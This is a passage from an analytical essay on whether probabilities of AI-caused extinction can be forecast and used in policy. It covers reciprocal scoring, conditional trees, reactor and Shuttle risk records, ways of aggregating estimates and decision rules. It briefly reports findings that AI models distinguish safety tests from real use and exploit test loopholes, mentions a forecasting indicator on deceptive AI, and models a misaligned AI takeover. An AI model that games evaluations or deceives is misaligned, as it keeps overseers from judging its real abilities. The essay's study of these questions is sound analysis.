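In June 2021, the researchers tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, and assigned them at random to three groups. In one group, the five people closest to the truth would each win $100. In another, the prizes went to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The control group had a lottery in which accuracy did not affect the chance of winning.

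| Group | Median error, best estimates | Median error, full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for closeness to the truth | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The scores are in standard deviations from the control group's average error, so lower is better. Reciprocal scoring and scoring against the truth both clearly beat the lottery. Reciprocal scoring worked as well as scoring against the truth on best estimates, but did slightly worse when the researchers also counted the low and high ends of each person's range.

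The experiment is good evidence that people will make an effort to predict skilled forecasters' answers, and that doing so makes their own forecasts more accurate. However, the superforecasters they were predicting were competing for an accuracy prize, and events would soon show whether those forecasts were right. On extinction by 2100, each team can only try to predict the other's forecast, and nothing outside the two teams gives either an incentive to be accurate.

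The objection that the method rewards shared error follows from the model that Karger and colleagues use to defend it. In the model, hard work gives each forecaster an independent and unbiased clue about the truth, so her best guess about the others' answers is the same as her best guess about the world. Suppose the clues instead share a bias:

clue = truth + shared error + individual error

Averaging many forecasts removes most of the individual error but none of the error that forecasters share. A forecaster who makes the shared error will be closer to the other team's median than one who has corrected it, and will therefore earn more.

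A second study by the same researchers shows how large a shared error can be. In August 2020, two teams of highly rated forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how much 13 policies would reduce that number. The teams did not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. They expected 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the actual number was just under 379,000. Their pooled median forecast for 2021 was 110,212 deaths, but about 317,000 people died in the first nine months of the year.

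The policy rankings could be right even if the forecasts of total deaths were too low. Some later research supports parts of the rankings, such as the low place the teams gave to a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But the teams also thought a three-week stay-at-home order would save more lives than any other single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Agreement between the teams did not show which of their conclusions would hold up.

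Applied to AI, the method would produce a different answer for each target group. Forecasters paid to match the tournament's superforecasters should give 0.38% for extinction by 2100, those paid to match its AI experts should give about 3%, and both could earn the full bonus. The method measures how well a forecaster understands the chosen group. Organisers can use it to get careful work from people who already trust that group, but nobody can use it to decide which group to trust.

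Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose that forecasters also predict how others will judge the quality of explanations and the value of questions. The value of a question is easier to examine than the quality of an explanation, because each forecaster can say how much the answer would change their mind.

### Early indicators

A conditional tree is a diagram of events that would raise or lower someone's estimate of a distant outcome. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) built trees for human extinction from AI by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking for events that were at least 10% likely and would strongly change the interviewee's estimate. They used the answers to write 75 precise forecasting questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters and 11 concerned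 experts then rated some of them.

A question is informative if the answer could change the forecast a lot and is not almost certain in advance. One superforecaster's answers show how the two combine. The question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would shut many people out of ordinary life, for instance by keeping at least 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. She put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1%. She gave the event a 0.5% chance and said that it would raise her estimate to 10%. If *r* is her estimate in case the event does not happen, the two cases must average out to her present figure:

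0.005 × 10% + 0.995 × *r* = 0.1%

This gives *r* ≈ 0.05%. The event would multiply her estimate by 100, and its absence would halve it. So half of the extinction risk she estimates comes from scenarios where the event happens by 2030.

McCaslin and colleagues score a question by how much of a forecaster's uncertainty its answer would remove on average. A question that settles the matter scores 100%. For one forecaster, one question scored about 25%, although the answer will almost certainly be no. The group's average for that question was only 3.55%, and most of that came from her. The others thought a yes was much more likely, but it would hardly change their estimates.

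The most informative question for the sceptical superforecasters was whether, by 2050, AI systems would unintentionally kill more than a million people and experts would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat. On average, they gave this a 6% chance and said it would make extinction 23 times as likely. One person could not consistently hold both views, because this scenario would then account for 138% of the total extinction risk. The averages combine people who disagree, including one with a very strong opinion. The question also combines the deaths with the failed response, so the answers don't show how much each contributed to the increase in risk.

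In a later survey, seven of these superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that AI causes such a disaster, the response fails, and experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and fairly cheap to make. If all three happened, they would raise their average estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.94% to 6.21%.

Among questions that resolve by 2030, the superforecasters found those from the interviews about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Even so, the best question would remove only about 6% of their uncertainty on average. For the concerned experts, the best question for 2030 would remove about 1%. Their best question overall, whether anyone will have built an AGI that passes tests of safe behaviour by 2070, would remove about 15%, but an answer in 2070 would be of little use to a government deciding what to do now.

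Indicators are also hard to word clearly. The short summary of one indicator for 2030 describes a "costly incident" involving a deceptive AI system. Under the full wording, the indicator is met if a leading laboratory publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively, even if nobody suffered a loss. The superforecasters said that a yes would, on average, roughly triple their estimate of the probability of extinction. They might not raise it that much if the report described a staged safety test.

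People's estimates can also change more without an indicator than they would with one. Between July 2023 and the later survey in early 2024, the superforecasters' average estimate of extinction rose from 0.25% to 0.94%, because two of them roughly quadrupled theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that either the events of those months or thinking through scenarios caused the increase. If thinking through scenarios can quadruple an estimate, the smaller changes that forecasters predict they would make in response to particular events are hard to rely on.

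McCaslin and colleagues suggest that future research ask participants for new estimates once the 2030 questions resolve, which would show whether people change their minds as they said they would. But forecasters can update just as their tree implies even if every estimate in it is wrong. McCaslin and colleagues also cite evidence that experts can beat extrapolation over 25 years on some political questions, though experts are much less accurate over that period than over two years or less. Nobody knows how far accuracy falls over 75 years.

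### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

In 1975 the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first thorough attempt to calculate the chance of a severe nuclear accident. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, mapped the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core, estimated the chance of each failure, and combined these estimates. The method resembles Carlsmith's six-step argument about AI, except that many of its inputs came from industrial records of real pumps and valves. The study estimated that American reactors would have one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation.

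Since then, the world's reactors have run for close to 20,000 reactor-years, so at the study's rate, about one core melt would be expected. Three well-known accidents have caused severe core damage: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. At that rate, the chance of three or more accidents is about 8%. But Fukushima destroyed three reactor cores, which brings the total to five. If core melts were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%.

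The two answers differ so much because a single tsunami disabled the safety systems of all three Fukushima reactors. Multiplying the probabilities of individual failures gives far too low a figure when one cause can produce them all. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration were sceptical partly because they thought many separate things would have to go wrong for AI to kill everyone. The reactor record is a reason to ask whether one cause could make several of those things go wrong together.

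The worldwide comparison is somewhat unfair to Rasmussen, who did not study Soviet designs such as Chernobyl's. The United States alone has had one such accident in roughly 4,500 reactor-years. His estimated rate implied about a 20% chance of at least one, so the American record is only weak evidence against it. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study's stated margins of error were much too narrow, but it couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. Both conclusions still seem fair. The study's account of how accidents begin has held up better than its estimate of how often they happen. It stressed small leaks and operator error, and both were central to the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

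The Space Shuttle offers a clearer test, because two groups had given very different estimates of its risk. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the shuttle Challenger. In his appendix to its report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

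The shuttles flew 135 times and NASA lost two, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If the engineers were right, the chance of exactly two losses was about 24%. If the managers were right, it was about one in a million. The record therefore favours the engineers by more than 250,000 to 1, whereas a century without an AI catastrophe would favour an estimate of 0.4% over one of 10% by only about 1.1 to 1. Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. Towards the end of the programme, NASA estimated in retrospect that the risk on those flights had been around 1 in 10.

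The disagreement between AI sceptics and worried researchers is a poor parallel to the one between NASA's managers and engineers. NASA's managers had a programme to defend and gave low estimates of risk, but some of the heads of AI companies also have a programme to defend and give high ones. People also remember the two historical cases because the estimates became notorious. A fair test would need a list of all such estimates, including those for dams, chemical plants and aircraft that turned out accurate or too pessimistic.

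The bigger difference is that reactors and shuttles were finished machines. Engineers could test the parts, and operators ran similar designs for years and learned from each failure. AI developers replace their systems every few months, and the systems that worry forecasters most do not exist yet. The reactor record also mainly tests estimates of the chance that an accident begins. Core damage at Three Mile Island released little radiation, while at Chernobyl it contaminated much of Europe. An estimate of the chance of extinction from AI has to cover the whole sequence of events, including whether people contain the damage.

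The engineering record does give a reason to distrust extremely small numbers. Suppose a shuttle manager had been 99% sure of 1 in 100,000 but allowed a 1% chance that the engineers were right. His overall estimate should have been

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011

or about 1 in 9,000, eleven times his original figure. At the end of the adversarial collaboration, the lowest sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.0001%. If that person gave even a 1% chance to the possibility that a risk of 3% is correct, the estimate would rise about 300-fold, to 0.03%. The same adjustment barely affects the tournament superforecasters' 0.38%, which would rise to about 0.41%.

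## Whether policy should rely on probabilities that cannot be verified

A government that asks experts about AI catastrophe gets estimates that nobody can check for accuracy, and the experts' records on other questions barely help it choose between the estimates. It can use the estimates anyway, combine them, replace them with another measure of uncertainty, or try to decide without them.

### The case against using the numbers

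In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should set these estimates aside. They don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events, or to researchers and companies using them. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with a set of similar past events (a reference class), a theory that has proved reliable, or a good record on similar questions.
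2. Forecasters have none of these for human extinction caused by AI.
3. Governments must justify costly policies to the public, and should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
4. Probabilities of extinction from AI should therefore not guide policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that how well a reference class fits is a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it uses for comparison, which is good enough for selling insurance. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. We can't tell from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or keep control of it.

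Governments sometimes have to judge a danger without a good reference class, though. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, so nobody can usefully calculate how often nuclear escalation happens, but defence ministries must still judge which moves would make it more likely. AI differs in that people disagree about whether the dangerous systems will ever exist, whereas everyone agrees that nuclear weapons exist and what they do.

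Defenders of forecasting also point to successes in politics. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. Some newspaper commentators in those weeks flatly predicted that Russia would not invade. However, the forecasters could follow troop movements and diplomacy day by day. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for such events, and a single success doesn't show that it works for human extinction caused by AI.

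The premise about theory is harder to dispute. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. They can also use physical assumptions and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers estimate when computers will match the brain's processing power, but those estimates don't address whether people would lose control of AI. Carlsmith organized his guesses into six steps, but he had no tested theory to derive them from.

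Narayanan and Kapoor support their premise about forecasting records with a thought experiment. One forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. Another does the same, but never gives a figure below 1%. They forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scored better. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that consistently overestimating small risks is undetectable.

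That conclusion is too strong, because the result depends on giving the two forecasters different events. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and the logarithmic score needs only about 100,000 questions. If all the questions concern events with true probabilities below 1%, it needs between 1,000 and 2,000. Organisers could run such a test on insurance claims or equipment failures. The test would show who exaggerates small risks in general, but not who is right about AI, so a weaker form of the premise still holds. This weaker form also fits the results of the 2022 tournament, where accuracy on short-run questions was unrelated to views about long-run risk.

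Narayanan and Kapoor add that the estimates are probably too high. One reason is that logarithmic scoring gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to an event that happens, which leads an unsure forecaster to choose a number near the top of her range. With extinction, forecasters have an incentive to guess low, because nobody would be left to score them. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, quote a warning that Metaculus forecasts are probably too optimistic for this reason. In March 2026, the site's mean estimate of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, and AI accounted for about three percentage points of that.

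The third premise is about politics. A reader who commented on the essay objected that uncertainty can be used to argue for restrictions as well as against them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a claim about a risk they consider impossible to estimate. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a respectable principle for a liberal state, but it is a moral default, not evidence that the risk is small. People who might die in an AI catastrophe haven't agreed to the risk, and they could equally demand a justification for letting companies continue.

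Numbers are also hard to avoid, because people can all use a word like "optimist" without noticing that they disagree. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to show that people interpret the same number in very different ways, and remark that 15% is about a thousand times too high for the label. This puts their own limit for optimism at around 0.015%.

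Their argument shows that a government should not justify a costly law by citing a survey median as if it were a measurement, but it does not show that the government can safely act as if the risk were negligible.

### Three averages of the same estimates

If officials combine many estimates to get a more reliable figure, they have to choose a method, and that choice can affect the result more than any new evidence. For example, if three experts put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 25%, the mean is 8.7% but the median is 1%.

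| Method | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Mean | 8.7% |
| Median | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.5% |

For the last method, the officials convert each probability into odds, multiply the three odds, take the cube root, and convert the result back into a probability.

The mean is the right estimate to use if exactly one of the experts is correct and the officials have no idea which. Each expert then has a one-in-three chance of being correct, so the overall risk is a third of 0.1% plus a third of 1% plus a third of 25%, or 8.7%. That is also the fair price, as a share of the payout, for a bet that the catastrophe will happen. But the mean depends mostly on the highest estimate, and would still be 8.3% if the two lower estimates were zero.

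The median estimate makes sense if officials suspect that extreme answers are mistakes, or if they only want to describe a typical expert. It does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, so a median of 1% would stay the same if the most worried expert's estimate rose from 25% to 99%.

The geometric mean of odds suits experts who have studied the same evidence and differ because each reads it with some error, as likely to multiply the odds as to divide them. If all three experts then see new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, officials get about 13% whether they combine the estimates before or after the update. With the arithmetic mean, they get 49% if they combine first and 29% if the experts update first, unless they also reweight the experts in light of the new evidence. However, the geometric mean is sensitive to tiny estimates. If the lowest expert said one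 in a billion instead of 0.1%, the combined figure before the update would fall a hundredfold, to 0.015%, while the arithmetic mean would hardly move.

The same choice explains why two estimates in Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which uses a version of Carlsmith's steps, differ so much. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, assuming that somebody invents AGI. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance that AI escapes human control and causes an existential catastrophe. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, picking one respondent's answer at random for each step. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%. About half of the simulations gave a probability below 3%, and about 5% gave 50% or more.

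The results are lopsided because a high number can't offset a low one when probabilities are multiplied. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% doesn't change that. Bates concludes that "means are misleading" when the inputs vary so widely, and that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

The simulation does not show that the chance of catastrophe is 1.6%. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the risk is 0.1% or 30%. The chance of catastrophe is then about 15%, the ordinary mean, because about 150 out of 1,000 planets in this position would suffer one. The geometric mean is only 1.7%. Bates illustrates the danger of means with a coin toss that creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none, where the average of five billion is a bad guide to whether we should expect to see any. But the five billion is a number of civilisations, not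 a probability. Averaging probabilities across equally likely cases gives the correct overall probability. Bates leaves open whether 1.6% would be the fair betting odds.

The simulations also combine answers from different people, as if a person's view of one step were unrelated to their view of the next. Bates admits that the method fails if the steps are related. It can still show something an average would not, such as a risk that is probably tiny but possibly enormous. Officials would then gain a great deal from finding out which it is, and might prepare a plan for each case instead of a single plan for a moderate risk.

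### Belief and plausibility

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes randomness from ignorance. In its example, someone is about to roll a six-sided die but has seen only three of the faces, one with a star and two blank.

- Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. Only one face is known to have a star, so belief in a star is 1/6.
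- Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against. Two faces are known to be blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6.
- Probability, on Lohn's account, is the share of the known evidence that favours the outcome. One of the three visible faces has a star, so it is 1/3.

An expert can express an opinion as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it will not (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). Then

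belief = *C*, plausibility = *C* + *I*, probability = *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*)

The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration began with a median of 25%. Two very different states of knowledge would produce that figure.

| Triplet [*C*, *N*, *I*] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert with the first triplet claims to know everything relevant and sees the future as a random outcome with a one in four chance of catastrophe. More research would be pointless, and a government could treat the 25% much as an insurer treats an accident rate. An expert with the second triplet knows almost nothing. The little evidence she has is three to one against a catastrophe, and she can't rule out much. A government should hesitate to base a law on her 25%, but it has a strong reason to fund research.

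The sceptics, at 0.1%, and the concerned group, at 25%, might even agree about the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe. The triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] give those two probabilities with the same belief of 0.05%. The groups would then disagree only about the strength of the evidence against a catastrophe. Lohn made up these triplets because nobody had asked either group for theirs. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

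Both questions take little effort to ask and are worth asking, but the answers have limits for a decision-maker. The numbers remain guesses, as Lohn concedes. His formula for probability is also a choice, because it assumes that the unknown part would divide in the same proportion as the known part. If the second expert instead split her ignorance evenly, her probability would be about 50%. An official who declines to choose how to divide the unknown part is left with a range from 0.1% to 99.7%, which is compatible with both doing nothing and stopping AI development altogether.

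Combining experts' opinions raises the problem of averages again in another form. Lohn gives the example of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to there being no catastrophe, belief and plausibility are both 4.2% under one standard rule, but 3% and 32% under another. Lohn calls these strange and varied results an important shortcoming.

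### Three decision rules for one policy

Governments could not decide what to do from a probability alone, even a perfectly reliable one. Suppose, using invented figures, that they are considering a ten-year worldwide halt on training AI models more capable than today's. The halt would cost $20 trillion in lost benefits and halve the risk of a global catastrophe. A catastrophe would kill 800 million people, which at $1.25 million per death is a cost of $1,000 trillion.

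A government that maximizes expected value multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. The expected benefit of the halt is 0.5 × *p* × $1,000 trillion, where *p* is the risk without it, so the benefit exceeds the cost if *p* is above 4%.

| Estimate of the risk | Expected benefit of the halt | Worth $20 trillion? |
|---|---|---|
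| Lowest expert, 0.1% | $0.5 trillion | no |
| Median, 1% | $5 trillion | no |
| Geometric mean of odds, 1.5% | about $7 trillion | no |
| Mean, 8.7% | $43.5 trillion | yes |
| Highest expert, 25% | $125 trillion | yes |

Whether the halt passes depends on how an official averages the same three expert estimates. If officials consider the experts equally likely to be right, an expected-value calculation must use the mean. Anyone who prefers another average must argue that it is a better way to interpret the experts' estimates, not just that it gives a more moderate number.

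The value placed on the loss matters as much as its probability. If officials count future generations and multiply the loss by 1,000, the halt is worth its cost at a risk of 0.004%, and even the lowest expert estimate justifies it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely his existence is. The comparison applies when the loss is so large that the probability no longer matters, but not to the $1,000 trillion loss, for which risks of 1% and 25% lead to different decisions.

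Another reader of their essay objected that policymakers need to know how much a measure would change the risk, which p(doom) does not measure. Analysts can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody intervenes, then estimate what a deflection mission would achieve. AI has no such baseline, because people create the danger and companies work on controlling their products for commercial reasons. If some countries ignored the halt and it removed only 5% of the risk, the halt would not be worth $20 trillion even if the risk were 25%, the highest expert estimate.

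Under a precautionary rule, a government acts without waiting for proof when an activity threatens serious and irreversible harm. None of the three experts rules out a catastrophe, so a strict version of the rule supports the halt at any of their estimates. The rule suits cases where probability estimates are unreliable and a mistake is permanent. But a halt may carry catastrophic risks too. Bates imagines a pandemic that kills everyone because governments had slowed the AI research that would have produced a cure. A strict rule would then forbid both imposing the halt and not imposing it. Officials would have to compare the two dangers, which requires at least a rough idea of how likely each one is.

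Narayanan and Kapoor favour the remaining rule, which is to adopt measures that are worthwhile across the whole range of estimates, including a negligible one. The halt fails this test because, if the risk is 0.1%, its harms are 40 times its benefits. A duty to report serious AI incidents might pass, since the reduction in ordinary fraud and hacking could be enough to justify it. This rule makes agreement easier, because sceptics can support the measures for their own reasons. But a measure can be worthwhile at every estimate and still be far from adequate at the high ones. If the true risk is 25% and the reporting duty removes a fiftieth of it, 24.5% remains.

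Another way to allow for the whole range is to choose the option whose worst possible mistake would cost the least. If governments adopt the halt and the lowest expert is right, they waste $19.5 trillion. If they reject it and the highest expert is right, they forgo a net gain of $105 trillion. This version of the rule supports the halt, so an official's promise to adopt a policy that suits all estimates does not specify which policy that is.

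### How much risk to accept for faster growth

Economists have tried to avoid the dispute about the true risk by asking how much risk would be acceptable. Growiec and Prettner imagine a planner who decides for all humanity whether to allow an AI takeover. Without a takeover, the economy grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no risk of extinction. With a takeover, it might grow by 30% a year, but there is some chance that the AI's goals are misaligned and everyone dies at once.

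The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called relative risk aversion, *θ*. The value of consumption *C*, measured as a multiple of what people need to survive, is

*u*(*C*) = (*C*<sup>1−*θ*</sup> − 1) ÷ (1 − *θ*)

If *θ* is 1, this becomes the logarithm of *C*, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value without limit. If *θ* is above 1, value cannot exceed 1 ÷ (*θ* − 1), so people who are already rich gain little from becoming vastly richer but would still lose everything in an extinction. The table shows the highest chance of immediate extinction that the planner accepts, with future benefits discounted at 3% a year.

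| Relative risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 45% |
| 1.5 | about 0.28% |
| 2 | about 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner consider values above 1 the most realistic and conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. (Their text gives the middle result as 0.0028%, a misprint for the 0.28% in their calculations.) With a cutoff of 0.28%, the planner would reject the gamble even on the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the chance of extinction, since the chance assuming a takeover must be at least that high. With a cutoff of 45%, the planner would accept it on most of the experts' median estimates.

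The results also depend on a less visible assumption about the ratio of people's consumption today to what they need to survive. The published figures are consistent with each other only if that ratio is about 47,000, which puts people so close to the limit on value that faster growth adds almost nothing. With a ratio of 50, the same formula gives an acceptable risk of about 9% for a *θ* of 1.5, more than 30 times the published figure. The approach replaces a dispute about an unverifiable probability with one about values and assumptions. Citizens can at least debate their values openly, although Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to fall to a few political leaders and company heads who seem unusually tolerant of existential risk.

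### Waiting for better evidence

All of these calculations assume that governments must decide now, but governments could instead wait until they know more. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". AI develops faster than evidence about its risks accumulates. Governments that act too early may lock in ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is weakest. The report makes no policy recommendations, and its contributors hold very different views of the danger. They include Kapoor, who was one of its writers, and Narayanan, Hinton and Russell, who were senior advisers.

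The invented halt gives a rough idea of what waiting could be worth. Suppose the three experts are equally likely to be right and a research programme could show which of them is. If governments decide now, they adopt the halt and expect a net gain of $23.5 trillion. If they wait for the research, they adopt it only if the risk turns out to be 25%, so the expected gain is a third of $105 trillion, or $35 trillion. The research is worth the difference, $11.5 trillion, which is far more than any such programme would cost. But a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, so waiting is worthwhile only if the delay adds less than about 1.15 percentage points to the chance of one.

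No known research programme could separate the three experts so cleanly, and delay doesn't guarantee better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become more likely to distinguish safety tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Testers could therefore miss dangerous abilities before release, and a government that waits for clear test results might get less reliable ones.

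## Why governments might respond to disasters and not to forecasts

Weak evidence is one reason for a government to delay acting on AI risk. Psychologists and political scientists have described others that would apply even if the forecasts were good. People underrate dangers they can't picture, voters give politicians little credit for prevention, legislatures can deal with only a few problems at once, and companies fight rules that would cost them money. A disaster can weaken each of these obstacles. Most of the research concerns floods, earthquakes and American regulation, so it applies only roughly to AI.

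### Dangers that nobody remembers

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman named this shortcut the availability heuristic in *Availability* (1973). In one experiment, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, and K is about twice as common there. But 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, because it is easier to think of words that start with K than of words with K in third place, like "make". The median answer was that first place is twice as common.

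Judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind usually works, because frequent events are easier to recall than rare ones. But nobody can recall an event that has never happened. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people then try to imagine a story that leads to the event, and consider it unlikely if no plausible story comes to mind. They also cite Robert Kates, who studied people managing land on flood plains and found that they treated the losses from recent floods as the largest worth worrying about. Yudkowsky (2008) extends this to human extinction, suggesting that people may underestimate the risk because it has never happened.

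The evidence for the availability heuristic is much better for judgments about letters than for judgments about catastrophes. Tversky and Kahneman presented their remarks on unique events as speculation and did not test them. The heuristic predicts that people become concerned after vivid examples, which need not be disasters, so it doesn't imply that people always underrate unprecedented dangers. Tversky and Kahneman expected many readers to have found an accidental nuclear war more likely after seeing a film about one, although no such war had happened. *Availability Cascades*, an article in the Stanford Law Review, describes mass scares over minor risks, including Alar, a chemical that farmers sprayed on apples, and the toxic waste at Love Canal.

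The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener has built a broader theory on this idea. In a "tragedy of the commons", many people each have a reason to overuse something they share, such as a fishery. Societies can learn from experience to act together and overcome such problems, according to CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of Wiener's lecture for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Rare catastrophes don't provide that experience. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, gives three reasons why societies neglect them: people have no examples to recall, their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of potential victims, and the threat of legal penalties does too little to deter those who create the danger.

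The last reason is incentives, which would remain a problem even if everyone judged the risk correctly. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $10 million. A safety measure that costs $50 million a year and halves the chance of an accident would save society an expected $500 million a year but the company only $5 million. Lipsitch (2016) argues that such incentives lead companies to act as if unpredictable risks were less likely than they are, and that some of the same factors affect governments. An official who ignores a 1% yearly risk has a 96% chance of finishing a four-year term without a disaster. Lipsitch suggests that governments could correct the companies' incentives through regulation or compulsory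 liability insurance.

Wiener adds that the public usually worries more than experts do about dangers it has experienced, but less about rare catastrophes. AI fits this pattern only partly, because experts disagree widely about its risks. Coxon's resignation post also reached a huge audience without any catastrophe to illustrate it. The public can evidently pay attention to a risk before a disaster, although viewing a post on a social network is very different from voting on the issue.

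### What voters reward

Politicians have little reason to prevent disasters if voters reward them only for providing relief afterward. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters in the United States do this. They matched presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with disaster damage and federal spending in each county. Relief spending included compensation to farmers for lost crops and grants to families, while preparedness spending included flood protection and planning for earthquakes. Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year, and the federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

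The gap widened over the period, as the table shows for the three years before each election, in 2008 dollars.

| Election | Relief per person | Preparedness per person | Preparedness per dollar of relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | 28 cents |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | 14 cents |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | 3 cents |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | 5 cents |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | 1 cent |

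These figures exclude a large programme of grants to fire departments, which grew after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and mostly concerned terrorism. Including those grants raises preparedness spending in the last period to $3.55 per person, or 5 cents per dollar of relief.

To estimate how spending affected votes, Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, disaster damage and the president's party's previous result there. They measured spending as the logarithm of dollars per person plus one. A one-unit increase in this measure for relief went with a gain of 0.454 percentage points for the president's party. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person would therefore gain it

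0.454 × [ln(10 + 1) − ln(1 + 1)] ≈ 0.77 percentage points

That works out at about $27,000 of relief per extra vote. For preparedness, the estimate was slightly below zero and statistically indistinguishable from it.

Yet preparedness was a bargain. A 1% increase over two election cycles went with a reduction of about 0.105% in damage during the next one. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million. The extra 1% cost about $6.7 million, so each dollar prevented $7.37 of damage in a single cycle. A levee keeps working after that, but it wears out, and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. Healy and Malhotra assume 6% wear and 4% interest a year, or about 26% and 17% over four years. The total saving from one dollar is then

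$7.37 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15

The $15 is an average over projects the government chose to fund, presumably the most urgent ones, and Healy and Malhotra expect further projects to save somewhat less. The margin of error around the 0.105% alone gives a range of roughly $3 to $27, though preparedness saves more than it costs even at the low end.

The study's results don't fit ordinary short-sightedness, despite the word "myopic" in its title. Voters did not reward relief more when it arrived just before an election, and they ignored preparedness even when a president started and finished the project within one term. They rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not collective relief such as clearing debris. Since only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, the study can't show whether voters are indifferent to prevention or prefer a payment to a public good. An AI safety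 rule would be a public good, so either explanation is discouraging for politicians who might champion one.

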